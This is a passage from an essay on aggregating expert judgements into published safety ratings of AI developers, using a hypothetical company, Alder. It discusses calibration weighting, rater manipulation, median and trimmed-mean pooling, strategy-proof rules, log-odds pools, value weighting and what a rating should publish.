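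Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, defend giving so much importance to calibration. They imagine two forecasters who each predict rain on 1,000 days, using ten probabilities from 5% to 95% on 100 days each. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as the forecasts say. For the second, it rains on 1% of the days given less than 50% and on 99% of the days given more. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has much the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17. (Nane and Cooke use a version of the score that is twice as large.)

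They see this as a fault in the Brier score, because events to which the second forecaster gives a 35% chance happen far less often than that. The objection is fair if people have to use the forecasts unadjusted. But an organiser who knows the second forecaster's record can replace every forecast below 50% with 1% and every forecast above it with 99%. The Brier score then falls to about 0.01, which the first forecaster could never match.

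The loyal engineer is more like the second forecaster. A sensible organiser would estimate her bias from one set of seed questions, correct her answers to another set, and base her weight on the corrected answers. This requires about twice as many questions, but it avoids discarding her knowledge because of an easily corrected bias.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

In 2008 Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the classical model against equal weighting in 45 studies, and the model scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this test favoured the model because it used the same seed questions that had set the weights and judged the results by the model's own formula.

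Colson and Cooke dealt with the first of these problems by cross-validation. In a study with ten seed questions, they used eight to set the weights and scored the result on the other two, then repeated this for all 45 possible choices of eight. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,000. But on new questions the performance-weighted combination typically scored only 1.44 times as high as the equally weighted one, compared with 3.36 times when the same questions were used to set and test the weights.

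*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of them because they gave narrower ranges. Equal weights were better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. So if Alder's readers mainly want the truth to fall inside the published range as often as stated, this evidence slightly favours equal weights.

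The gain for single estimates is also modest. Cooke and colleagues used the plain average of the experts' middle estimates as a benchmark. Its typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination and 1.46 times that of an equally weighted combination of the experts' full distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining the full distributions. Weighting reduced the error by a further factor of only 1.65 / 1.46 = 1.13, even though it was tested on the same questions used to set the weights.

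The differences between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If some experts had only been lucky, the shuffled panels would have looked much like the real ones. Instead, the real panels had stronger top performers and larger differences between members than chance could plausibly produce. Good experts are also fairly rare. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individuals in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

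Earlier tests were less favourable. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies. Both tests removed one seed question at a time and used the rest to predict it. Colson and Cooke argue that this method is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert always gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another always gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's forecasts fit the remaining tosses four times as well as the second's, so the first expert gets four-fifths of the weight. The combined forecast for the removed toss is then 68% heads, although it was a tail.

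The argument is sound, but Cooke invented the model and co-wrote most of the evidence in its favour, so his reputation depends partly on the result. He and his colleagues have published their data, so others can check it. Simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gave more mixed results. With eight simulated experts and 20 seed questions, choosing the best cut-off gave almost all the weight to one or two experts. Errors on new questions were between 94% and 101% of those with equal weights, compared with between 81% and 84% without a cut-off. Choosing the cut-off had improved scores in Colson and Cooke's real studies, but they made that comparison on the same questions that had set the weights. An organiser with few seed questions should probably not use a cut-off.

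### Few seeds, related seeds and unsuitable seeds

Ten seed questions are too few for precise weights. In the table above, a rater with two true values outside the 90% ranges scored 0.30. If a third value had fallen above the top of its range, making the counts 0, 3, 4 and 3, the score would have been 0.06 and the rater would have lost four-fifths of the weight. Even a perfectly calibrated rater has a 7% chance of having at least three of ten true values fall outside the ranges. Colson and Cooke also found that removing one question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

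Most of their studies had between 7 and 17 seed questions, and performance weights sometimes did worse than equal weights on new questions. In the worst case, a study called San Diego, the performance-weighted combination scored 0.44 times as high as the equally weighted one. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that the chi-squared approximation is not very good with few questions, though it can detect large differences between experts.

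The calculation also assumes that the seed questions are independent. If a single surprise affects many of the answers, a well-calibrated expert can miss them all at once. In Calleo's most extreme simulation, with 100 closely related questions, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. In a real study of political violence, 21 seed questions contained about as much information as 11 independent ones.

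In the same study, all 15 experts whom Calleo scored did badly, with calibration scores below 0.001, but the model still gave 98% of the weight to one of them. An organiser should therefore look at the scores as well as the weights. If all of Alder's raters do badly on the seed questions, even the best of them may not deserve much trust.

Bias from a rater's interests is also harder to measure when the seed questions are related. If several of Alder's testers leave unexpectedly in March, and ten seed questions concern work due in April, all insiders may make forecasts that are too optimistic, including those with no loyalty to Alder. Calleo notes that one set of outcomes can't fully separate an expert's bias from a surprise that affected all the questions. This is another reason to draw seed questions from different months.

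Accurate answers to seed questions are most useful when those questions resemble the ones that matter. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for instance, the seed questions were about past changes in food prices and the real questions were about future changes. The match is worse for Alder, because someone who knows how many days the testers had may not know whether the tests could find a rare and catastrophic fault. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on checkable questions as necessary for trusting an estimate of something nobody can observe. By that standard, a poor result on the seed questions is a good reason to reduce a rater's weight, but a good result is not enough to show that the rater's other estimates can be trusted.

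### Earning weight and then misusing it

Raters with an interest in the result can also exploit the weighting. An Alder engineer can answer the seed questions honestly, earn a large weight, and then exaggerate his answer to the question he cares about.

Suppose he is one of twelve raters and adds 20 points to his rating of Alder's testing. With equal weights, the final score rises by about 1.7 points (20 / 12). If his excellent answers to the seed questions have earned him 60% of the weight, it rises by 12 points. Performance weights can therefore make exaggeration about seven times as effective for people who know enough to earn the weight. A campaigner with good sources could use the same strategy to lower the score.

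Cross-validation wouldn't reveal this, because it tests the weights only on other seed questions, which the engineer also answered honestly. The success of performance weights in 42 of 49 studies is therefore not evidence that they are safe when raters care about the final answer. Neyman argues that researchers have studied experts' strategic behaviour too little, given its importance.

A knowledgeable rater can also manipulate the calibration score itself. Suppose an engineer knows the answers to all ten seed questions, and her ranges give a result of 0, 5, 5 and 0, which scores 0.55. She could deliberately set one range too high, changing the result to 1, 4, 5 and 0 and raising her score to 0.68. Calleo reports that critics complain the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Colson and Cooke reply that the full score, including information and the cut-off, rewards honesty in the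 long run, but ten questions are too few to count as a long run.

#### Hiding the seed questions

For facts and short-term forecasts, the obvious remedy is the random draw suggested earlier, in which an auditor checks ten of the panel's 40 questions and raters can't tell in advance which ten. If the engineer exaggerates only on the five questions that affect Alder's rating most, the auditor has a 78% chance of checking at least one of them.

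However, the organiser can check an exaggerated answer without detecting the exaggeration. One wrong answer among ten barely affects most scores and, as the example above shows, can even improve the calibration score. The organiser should therefore compare each rater's errors on the questions that matter most to Alder with their errors on the rest. This requires many more than ten checked answers, or a sample weighted towards the important questions. If the organiser also pays for accuracy and checks only one answer in four, the payment for each checked answer must be four times as large to create the same incentive.

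Hiding the seed questions doesn't work for an overall grade. The engineer knows that no auditor will check whether Alder's testing deserved an 80, so he or she can answer everything else honestly and misreport the grade without being caught.

#### Limiting what a good record can buy

A better approach is to give raters extra weight only on questions like those they have answered well before. Insiders with a good record on facts would get more weight on factual questions, such as how long the testers had and what they found. People with no stake in Alder would then turn those facts into a grade, or the organiser could calculate it by a rule published in advance. The engineer could still exaggerate the facts, though an auditor might check them. But the rule may miss something that only insiders know how to judge.

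The organiser can also cap the weight of any one rater. With a cap of 20%, the engineer's 20 extra points would raise the final score by 4 points instead of 12. The cap would make the rating somewhat less accurate if he was honest and far better informed than everyone else, but it would limit the influence of a rater who had merely been lucky on ten questions. Insiders may all exaggerate in the same direction, so the organiser should also cap each group's combined weight.

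Repeated assessments give raters a reason to protect their record. This year's forecasts can become next year's seed questions, so a rater who exaggerates now will carry less weight in later assessments. This prospect is less likely to deter raters who plan to leave the panel or can soon sell their shares.

### Other ways to set the weights

The next table compares performance weights with three alternatives. It uses the groups' scores after the correction for severity: 68 from insiders, 65 from auditors, 60 from users and 45 from affected groups. All the weights except the equal ones are invented.

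| Basis of the weights | Insiders | Auditors | Users | Affected groups | Alder's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for each group | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 59.5 |
| Accuracy on seed questions | 50% | 35% | 10% | 5% | 65.0 |
| Access to evidence | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 63.2 |
| Declared interest | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 60.3 |

*Equal weights* need no seed questions, and nobody can gain extra influence by answering strategically. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) repeats Bolger and Rowe's point that equal weights also avoid the uncertainty of estimating weights. However, they give a rater who knows nothing as much influence as one who knows a great deal. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging in panels of language models was competitive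 when all the models were good, but became fragile when unreliable ones joined.

Equal weights are riskiest for quantities with no upper limit, such as how many people a fault might harm. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' errors on such estimates seem to include some enormous ones. If so, the average may not stabilize as more experts join. A score from 0 to 100 limits how far one rater can shift the average.

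*Weights by access* are easy to justify, because a rater who read the test records should know more about the tests than one who didn't. An organiser can also verify access without seed questions. But a rater can see a lot of evidence and still judge it badly. Alder also controls much of the access, so it could reduce a critical auditor's influence by withholding documents. A rater's weight should therefore never fall because Alder refused a request. Using seniority or reputation instead of access would be even worse. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that how well experts forecast does not correlate with their citations or status.

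*Weights by declared interest* penalise raters for being open. An employee who declares his shares loses influence he would have kept by hiding them. These weights also favour people who know little. In the example of the ten claims, these would be the users, whose Brier score was almost twice the insiders'. A low weight also reduces a bias without removing it. If insiders are 19 points too high and have 10% of the weight, they still add 1.9 points to the result, and the organiser has given up most of their knowledge. Declarations are more useful for deciding whose answers to check for bias, and for limiting the weight of raters whose stake is large and whose answers nobody can check.

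Equal weights for each group are a sensible starting point for a first assessment of Alder with perhaps ten seed questions. The organiser could let performance weights count for a quarter of the result, which would give 0.25 × 65.0 + 0.75 × 59.5 = 60.9. If the same pattern later held across 40 questions from several quarters, raising that share to half would give 62.3. The organiser should choose these shares before seeing anyone's score for Alder, since even this small choice can move the result in a direction somebody wants.

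## Combining the ratings and publishing the result

*Pooling* means combining several raters' numbers into one by a fixed rule. The most familiar rule is to take the mean, but this gives raters more influence the more they exaggerate. Suppose five people rate Alder's testing 40, 50, 55, 60 and 65, for a mean of 54. If the person who gave 65 gives 100 instead, the mean rises to 61, while the median, or middle rating, stays at 55.

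A *trimmed mean* is a compromise. The organiser drops the highest and lowest ratings, here one of each, and averages the rest.

| Who writes 100 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54 | 55 | 55 |
| The highest rater | 61 | 55 | 55 |
| The two highest raters | 69 | 68.3 | 55 |
| The three highest raters | 78 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Only the lowest rater | 66 | 60 | 60 |

Exaggerated ratings distort the median least until most of the panel exaggerates, and then the median does worse than the mean. A single rater can also move the median by changing their rating from one side of it to the other, but only as far as the next rating, which here is 60.

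Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, give a theoretical argument for trimming. In their model, up to *k* raters on a panel know what everyone else will report, can work together and can report anything. The worst-case error is smallest when the organiser drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averages the rest. The proof covers yes-or-no reports and absolute error, and it holds only while manipulators are a small enough share of the panel. The damage depends on that share, so a bigger panel with the same proportion of manipulators is no safer. The organiser has to guess *k*. If all three insiders on a panel of twelve want the same result, *k* should be at least three.

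The median resists exaggeration, but if everyone is honest and their errors follow a normal distribution, its standard error for a large panel is about 25% larger than the mean's. More seriously, medians and trimming discard a lone dissenter's rating, and the dissenter may be the only engineer who saw a test fail. If four raters give Alder about 70 and she gives it 20, the median will still be about 70. An organiser who uses the median should therefore also publish the dissenting reasons, in a form that protects the people who gave them.

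### When a median removes the reason to exaggerate

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out when raters gain nothing by misreporting. His result requires *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that each rater has a favourite final score and likes other scores less the further they are from it in either direction.

Suppose a rater wants the result to be 65 and the median is 55. Any rating she gives above 55 leaves the median unchanged, and a lower one can only move it further from 65, so she can't do better than to write 65. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no rater can get a result she prefers by misreporting the one she wants.

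Moulin showed that every strategy-proof, efficient rule that treats raters alike takes the median of the raters' numbers and a smaller set of fixed ballots. Efficient here means that the result lies between the lowest and highest favourites. An organiser who wants companies to bear the burden of proof could add two fixed ballots of 0 to the five ratings above. The median would fall from 55 to 50, and raters with single-peaked preferences would still have no reason to exaggerate.

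Some raters don't have such preferences. A campaigner might welcome a terrible score, which makes headlines, or an excellent one, which shows that the campaign worked, but not a score in between.

A bigger difficulty is that the score a rater wants published may differ from the score they think is deserved. An Alder shareholder who thinks the testing deserves 40 may want the published score to be as high as possible. His preferences are single-peaked, with the peak at 100, so he writes 100 and raises the median from 55 to 60. Moulin's theorem ensures that raters have no reason to hide the score they want, but the organiser gets honest judgements only from raters who want the published score to be right.

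Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, apply the same idea to grades. Under their conditions, the only strategy-proof rules choose the grade at a fixed place in the order, such as the median or the second highest. Balinski and Laraki consider it reasonable to assume that most judges want the final grade to be close to the one they believe is correct. That assumption is less plausible for people who own shares in Alder or are suing it.

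No rule can stop every rater who simply wants to push a grade up or down, but the median gives fewer of them the chance than the mean does. With the mean, all five raters can move the result either way. With a median of 55, only the raters at 40, 50 and 55 can raise it, and only those at 55, 60 and 65 can lower it. A rater who wants to move the result in a given direction therefore has at most a 60% chance of being able to.

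Balinski and Laraki also prove that no grading rule is strategy-proof when raters care about who ranks above whom. A rater who wants Alder to beat a competitor can raise Alder's grade or lower the competitor's. League tables attract readers, but they give raters with a stake in the result a further reason to misreport.

### Letter grades and divided panels

The median also works directly on letter grades, whereas the Future of Life Institute converts them into points before averaging. Suppose one company gets three Bs, and another gets two As and an F. If an A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and an F 0, the first company has the higher average, 3.0 to 2.67. If an A is worth 5 instead, the second does, 3.33 to 3.0. The medians are B and A on any scale, but they hide the F, which many readers would reasonably want to know about.

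Balinski and Laraki's version, the *majority grade*, is the median, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of judges is even. According to *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023), the method was originally meant only for awarding grades, as in wine tasting, and a majority would reject any grade above the median. Balinski and Laraki tested it at a wine competition near Bordeaux in 2006, where 60 judges, mostly in juries of five, tasted 1,247 wines.

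Under the competition's usual system, judges scored 14 attributes of each wine, and the total decided the medal. Balinski and Laraki cite strong evidence that judges chose the medal first and then filled in points to match. People who score dozens of indicators for an AI developer could do the same, so a long form doesn't guarantee careful judgement. Under the new system, judges chose from five descriptions, ranging from "Excellent" to "Mediocre", but 97% of the grades used only three of them, and one evaluator recommended a longer scale.

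Medians are unreliable when a panel splits into two camps. If five insiders rate a developer 80 and four members of affected groups rate it 35, the median is 80. Replacing one insider with another affected person who also rates it 35 lowers the median to 35.

Jennings's *linear median* is steadier than the ordinary median. On a scale from 0 to 100, it is the highest score *y* for which at least *y*% of the raters gave *y* or more. With five ratings of 80 and four of 35, it gives 55.6, because five-ninths of the raters gave at least that much. With four ratings of 80 and five of 35, it gives 44.4, so one changed rating moves the result by 11 points, compared with 45 for the ordinary median. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is the only strategy-proof rule that is also proportional, meaning that if 40%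 of raters say 100 and the rest say 0, for instance, the result is 40. The thesis that introduced the rule, *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*, presents better handling of polarised voters as one benefit of relaxing Balinski and Laraki's conditions.

### Adding raters of one kind

Using the median limits how much a rater can gain by exaggerating, but a company can still raise its score by supplying more raters. Suppose a panel has three people from each of the four groups, and everyone gives their group's vignette-corrected score: 68 for insiders, 65 for auditors, 60 for users and 45 for affected groups. The two middle ratings are 60 and 65, so the median is 62.5. If Alder encourages nine more employees to take part and they all say 68, insiders make up 12 of the 21 raters and the median rises to 68.

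The organiser can prevent this by combining the ratings within each group first, then combining the four results. However many employees join, the insiders still contribute a single 68, and the equally weighted mean stays at 59.5.

Whoever defines the groups can then influence the result. If the organiser splits the insiders into engineers and sales staff, and both groups give a rating of 68, the mean of the five groups is 61.2. A campaign organisation could likewise ask for a separate group for each kind of harm. Before recruiting anyone, the organiser should therefore fix the groups and decide where to count a person who belongs to two.

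Within a group, a median is a good choice because it limits the influence of one extreme member. A weighted mean is better for combining the groups' ratings because, with only four numbers, a median would give the same result whether affected groups gave a 45 or a 5. Neither step removes a bias that a whole group shares.

### Linear and logarithmic pools

Probabilities need separate treatment because the difference between 98% and 99.9% can matter more than the difference between 50% and 60%. A *linear pool* is the ordinary weighted average. A *logarithmic pool* averages the logarithms of the odds instead. With weights *wᵢ* that add up to 1, the pooled probability *p* of a yes-or-no event satisfies

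ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = Σ *wᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*))

Neyman illustrates the difference with a monster hiding under one of three beds. Two people each look under a different bed, see nothing, give that bed a 0.04% chance and split the rest equally between the other two. A linear pool gives the bed neither person checked about 50%. A logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which is far more sensible because it gives more weight to each person's evidence against the bed they checked. Neyman adds that logarithmic pools have usually outperformed linear ones on real data.

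The same property makes them vulnerable to raters with interests of their own. Suppose an engineer gives a 95% chance that Alder will finish its weapons tests before its next release, and a user who knows nothing about the tests gives 50%.

| Engineer's forecast | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 72.5% | 81.3% |
| 99.9% | 75.0% | 96.9% |

If the engineer exaggerates her forecast from 95% to 99.9%, the linear pool rises by 2.5 percentage points and the logarithmic pool by almost 16. If she says 100%, the logarithmic pool is 100% whatever the other raters say, unless one of them says 0%, which leaves the pool undefined. An organiser can limit the problem by treating forecasts above 98% as 98% and those below 2% as 2%. The engineer's 99.9% would then give a logarithmic pool of 87.5%. A linear pool or a median is safer when raters have large stakes and aren't paid for accuracy.

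*Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends strategy-proof rules to forecasts of quantities, for cases where forecasters can't be paid for accuracy because the event is too distant or too catastrophic. It mentions the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows its advisory committees about 70% of the time and has faced controversy over committee members' conflicts of interest.

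One of Laraki and Varloot's rules takes the median separately at each cutoff. Suppose three raters put the chance that Alder will fix at most six of its next 12 serious faults at 10%, 30% and 70%. The pooled chance is then 30%, and the organiser repeats this for at most seven, at most eight and so on. No rater can bring any pooled chance closer to their own belief by giving a false forecast. But if the raters have the same order of optimism at every cutoff, the result is just the middle rater's forecast. Laraki and Varloot also offer a rule that reflects all the raters in proportion to their weights.

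### Raters who learned the same thing

In Neyman's example, two people each start out thinking that a coin of unknown bias has a one-half chance of coming up heads. Each then sees one flip land heads and raises the estimate to two-thirds. If they saw the same flip, the right combined estimate is still two-thirds, but if they saw different flips, there have been two heads and it is three-quarters.

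Either pool gives two-thirds in both cases. When raters have separate evidence, the organiser should therefore push the pooled probability further from the starting point. Statisticians call this *extremizing*, or sharpening. With a starting point of 50%, a common method is to multiply the log-odds by a factor. A factor of 2 turns 80% (odds of 4 to 1) into 94% (odds of 16 to 1).

*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes how the best method changes gradually from averaging, when forecasters share all their information, to something like voting, when they share none. In one of its examples, the best combined forecast rises from 2/3 to 4/5 as the overlap shrinks. Neyman reports that doubling the average log-odds (a total weight of 2) has done well on real data. But *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information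 Diversity* (2014) notes that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no sharpening, because its members know a lot and work together.

The members of Alder's panel will have read the same evidence file and discussed it, so they are more like the team of superforecasters than like people watching separate coins. The organiser should sharpen the panel's forecasts only if past results show that its forecasts were too cautious. Sharpening also magnifies a shared bias. If the evidence supports 60% but loyal insiders all say 80%, doubling the log-odds increases the error from 20 percentage points to 34.

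The same reasoning limits how much confidence a large group deserves. If *m* raters' errors all have the same variance and a correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average is as precise as that of

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent raters. Six insiders with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 6 / 3.5 = 1.7 independent raters, and a hundred are worth slightly less than two. Someone who had left the company or tested the model from outside would add more than another dozen colleagues from the same meetings.

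Agreement can also mislead when the method of combining ratings gives it extra weight. Carvalho and Larson propose that raters repeatedly revise their opinions, giving more weight to opinions close to their own, until they converge. In their example, three experts put the probability of an outcome at 90%, 5% and 20%. The plain average is 38.3%, but their method gives 31.8% because the expert at 90% is far from the other two. This may help if outliers are usually mistaken. But it would reduce the influence of the best evidence if the two low forecasts came from campaigners who had read the same leaked email, and the high one came from an engineer who had seen the finished test records.

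### Weights for facts and weights for values

*Accuracy weights* determine how much the organiser relies on each rater about facts, and a good record on seed questions can justify a larger one. *Value weights* determine how much each kind of harm counts. Being good at predicting test results does not entitle an engineer to more say in whether harm to users in distress matters more than help with weapons.

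In the earlier example, Alder deserved 90 for its weapons testing and 30 for its testing for harm to users in distress. Accuracy weights help to establish those two scores, and value weights then determine where the total falls between them. If the organiser keeps the two steps separate, a reader who accepts the facts but holds different values can quickly recalculate the total.

#### Should affected groups count for more?

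People harmed by an AI model often had no part in the decision that caused the harm and no share of the profits. Users can switch to another product and employees can resign, but someone targeted with fake images made by a model can do neither. Affected people may also know better than anyone how serious the harm is. If they are a small minority on a panel of engineers and auditors, giving each panelist's rating equal weight repeats the imbalance that may have led the company to neglect them.

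On the other hand, it is hard to say who is affected. An engineered pandemic would threaten everyone, but the people who come forward will mostly be those whom current products have harmed. Giving them extra weight could reduce attention to catastrophes that have not happened yet. Organisations that claim to represent victims may not represent those who never joined. Extra weight could also count harm twice if the criteria already reflect how many people a fault harms and how badly. Finally, a family suing over a chatbot's advice may gain if testing for that harm counts for more.

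The case for giving extra weight to affected groups' ratings is strongest for harms that fall on identifiable people and weakest for catastrophes that would affect everyone. It applies only to judgments about values, so it gives no reason to trust these groups more on factual questions, such as how many days the outside testers had.

#### Swing weighting

Asking people how important each harm is, on a scale of 1 to 10, produces numbers with no clear meaning. *Swing weighting*, a standard method in decision analysis, asks about specific improvements instead. The organiser could use the testing scale from earlier, which runs from no tests at all to outside specialists checking the fix for every serious fault:

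> Imagine a developer that tests for neither harm, and you can raise its testing for one of them to the top of the scale. Which would you choose? Give that improvement 100 points, then give the other a number that shows how much it is worth in comparison.

Suppose a member of an affected group gives 100 points to testing for harm to users in distress and 50 to weapons testing. Dividing each number by the total gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Alder scored 30 on distress testing and 90 on weapons testing, so its combined score is (2/3) × 30 + (1/3) × 90 = 50. If an engineer gives 100 points to weapons testing and 40 to distress testing, the weights are about 0.71 and 0.29, and Alder's combined score is 73.

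If these two have an equal say, the average of their weights gives Alder a score of 61.4. If the member of the affected group has twice the engineer's say, the score is 57.6. Giving affected groups more say changes the score by about 4 points here, much less than the 23-point difference between the two people.

The points a criterion gets should depend on where its scale starts and ends. If every developer already tests well for weapons and the scale covers only the last quarter of the possible improvement, the swing from bottom to top should get fewer points, even though the weapons are as dangerous as before. Asking directly how important weapons testing is would miss this.

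The organiser should also check that people accept what their weights imply. The affected person's weights mean that a 10-point increase in a developer's score for distress testing counts as much as a 20-point increase for weapons testing. If she disagrees with that, she should revise her weights. Everyone should set their weights before seeing any developer's scores. Otherwise, an Alder shareholder who knows that Alder scored 90 for weapons testing could put nearly all his weight on that category.

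### Alder's final score

The raters in Alder's main example gave a single overall grade, which mixes facts with values, so the organiser can't apply the two kinds of weight separately. The organiser can still see how much the choice between groups matters by applying different weights to the four corrected ratings.

| Who gets the most weight | Insiders | Auditors | Users | Affected groups | Alder's score |
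|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the most access to evidence | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 63.2 |
| Nobody | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 59.5 |
| Groups that bear the most harm | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 55.8 |

Reversing the weights changes the score by 7.4 points. A serious disagreement about which raters to trust is therefore enough to overturn a claim that Alder beats a competitor on 57, but not a claim that it scores about 60.

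Those three scores leave out chance error. If each group's corrected rating has a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, either set of unequal weights gives a standard error of

4 × √(0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 2.2

The range is 51 to 68, which extends about two standard errors below 55.8 and above 63.2, rounded outwards. It doesn't account for errors in the vignettes' reference scores or any bias from the raters' interests.

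### What to publish

A useful summary of Alder's result could be quite short:

> Alder's testing before release scored 60 out of 100, with a range of 51 to 68. The group scores were 68 for insiders, 65 for auditors, 60 for users and 45 for affected groups. The range allows for chance error and different group weights, but not for errors in the reference scores, which could move every figure by about 5 points, or for any remaining bias from raters' interests. The organiser fixed the method before collecting the ratings and will compare the panel's forecasts with events by 31 January 2028.

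The summary should show each group's result next to the total. A reader who sees only the 60 might think that everyone found the testing mediocre, when insiders thought it fairly good and affected groups thought it poor. The summary should also link to the number of raters in each group, the number of people who declined, the uncorrected scores and the raters' reasons, within the limits needed to protect insiders.

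Fixing the method in advance matters because even reasonable choices can change the result a lot. With uncorrected scores, Alder gets 68.5 under the weights that favour insiders and 54 under the reversed weights. An organiser who chose the weights after seeing these results could move Alder by more than 14 points without inventing any evidence. A dated plan should specify the groups, weights, corrections, pooling rules and treatment of missing answers. If something unexpected forces a change, the organiser should publish the result under both the original and the revised method.

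Stelling and colleagues criticise companies for revising their safety frameworks without change logs, since outsiders then can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise. Organisers should meet the same standard by publishing a change log with each new edition of their ratings. SaferAI's first ratings covered all of a company's public documents, while the later study covers only its framework, so a change in a company's score between the two may not mean that the company has changed.

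Ties to AI developers should appear beside the scores they might affect, because few people who see the ranking will read a note at the back saying that a rater advised the company. The disclosure should cover the ties of the organiser and its funders as well as those of the raters.

*Scoring against outcomes* helps readers decide whether to trust the next edition. Once the outcomes are known, the organiser should publish the Brier score of the pooled forecasts, of each group and of a plain average. It should publish the unsuccessful forecasts too, because readers can't judge accuracy from the successes alone. If the plain average keeps doing as well as the method with corrections and special weights, the organiser should use the plain average.

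### When the score improves but the practice doesn't

One of the main reasons to publish ratings is that companies respond to them. But companies can also respond by trying to raise their scores rather than improve their safety practices. Stelling and colleagues published suggestions for improving each score they gave, and a company could follow much of this advice by rewriting a document, without running any more tests. The researchers accept that public assessment may encourage companies to make promises mainly for the sake of their reputation.

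The law may discourage empty promises a little, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. But a company could avoid that risk by making vaguer promises, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

An organiser can check whether a higher score reflects better practices by auditing a few that don't count towards the score, without telling the company in advance which ones. Suppose Alder's score rises from 60 to 75 after it publishes a new policy, but it still fixes only 7 of its 12 serious faults and gives outside testers no more time than before. The policy may take a while to have an effect, but if the audited practices are no better a year later, the rise probably came from the document alone.

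### A checklist for published ratings

The following questions apply to any rating of a developer's safety practices, including one with no interested raters on the panel.

| Question | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| What does the score measure? | The headline refers to "safety", but the evidence consists of policies and promises |
| Who gave the ratings, and what could they gain? | The list of raters gives job titles but no shares, fees, lawsuits or public campaigns |
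| Who is missing? | Nobody says how many people declined or which groups they came from |
| Did raters answer before seeing other scores? | The scores are close together although the evidence is thin |
| Could one group outnumber the rest? | There is one average for the whole panel and no result for each group |
| How does the rating treat missing evidence? | Companies that answered a survey take the top places, and silence earns the same score as a known failure |
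| Does the order depend on the weights? | A small, reasonable change in the weights reverses two companies, but the table shows exact ranks |
| Did the organiser fix the method first? | There is no dated plan, or the criteria changed without a comparison under the old ones |
| Do agreeing ratings rest on separate evidence? | Several ratings cite the same documents, or each other |
| Could events prove any of it wrong? | There are no dated forecasts and no record of how earlier ones turned out |
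| Can a company raise its score without changing its practice? | The score jumps after a new document appears, while audited facts stay the same |
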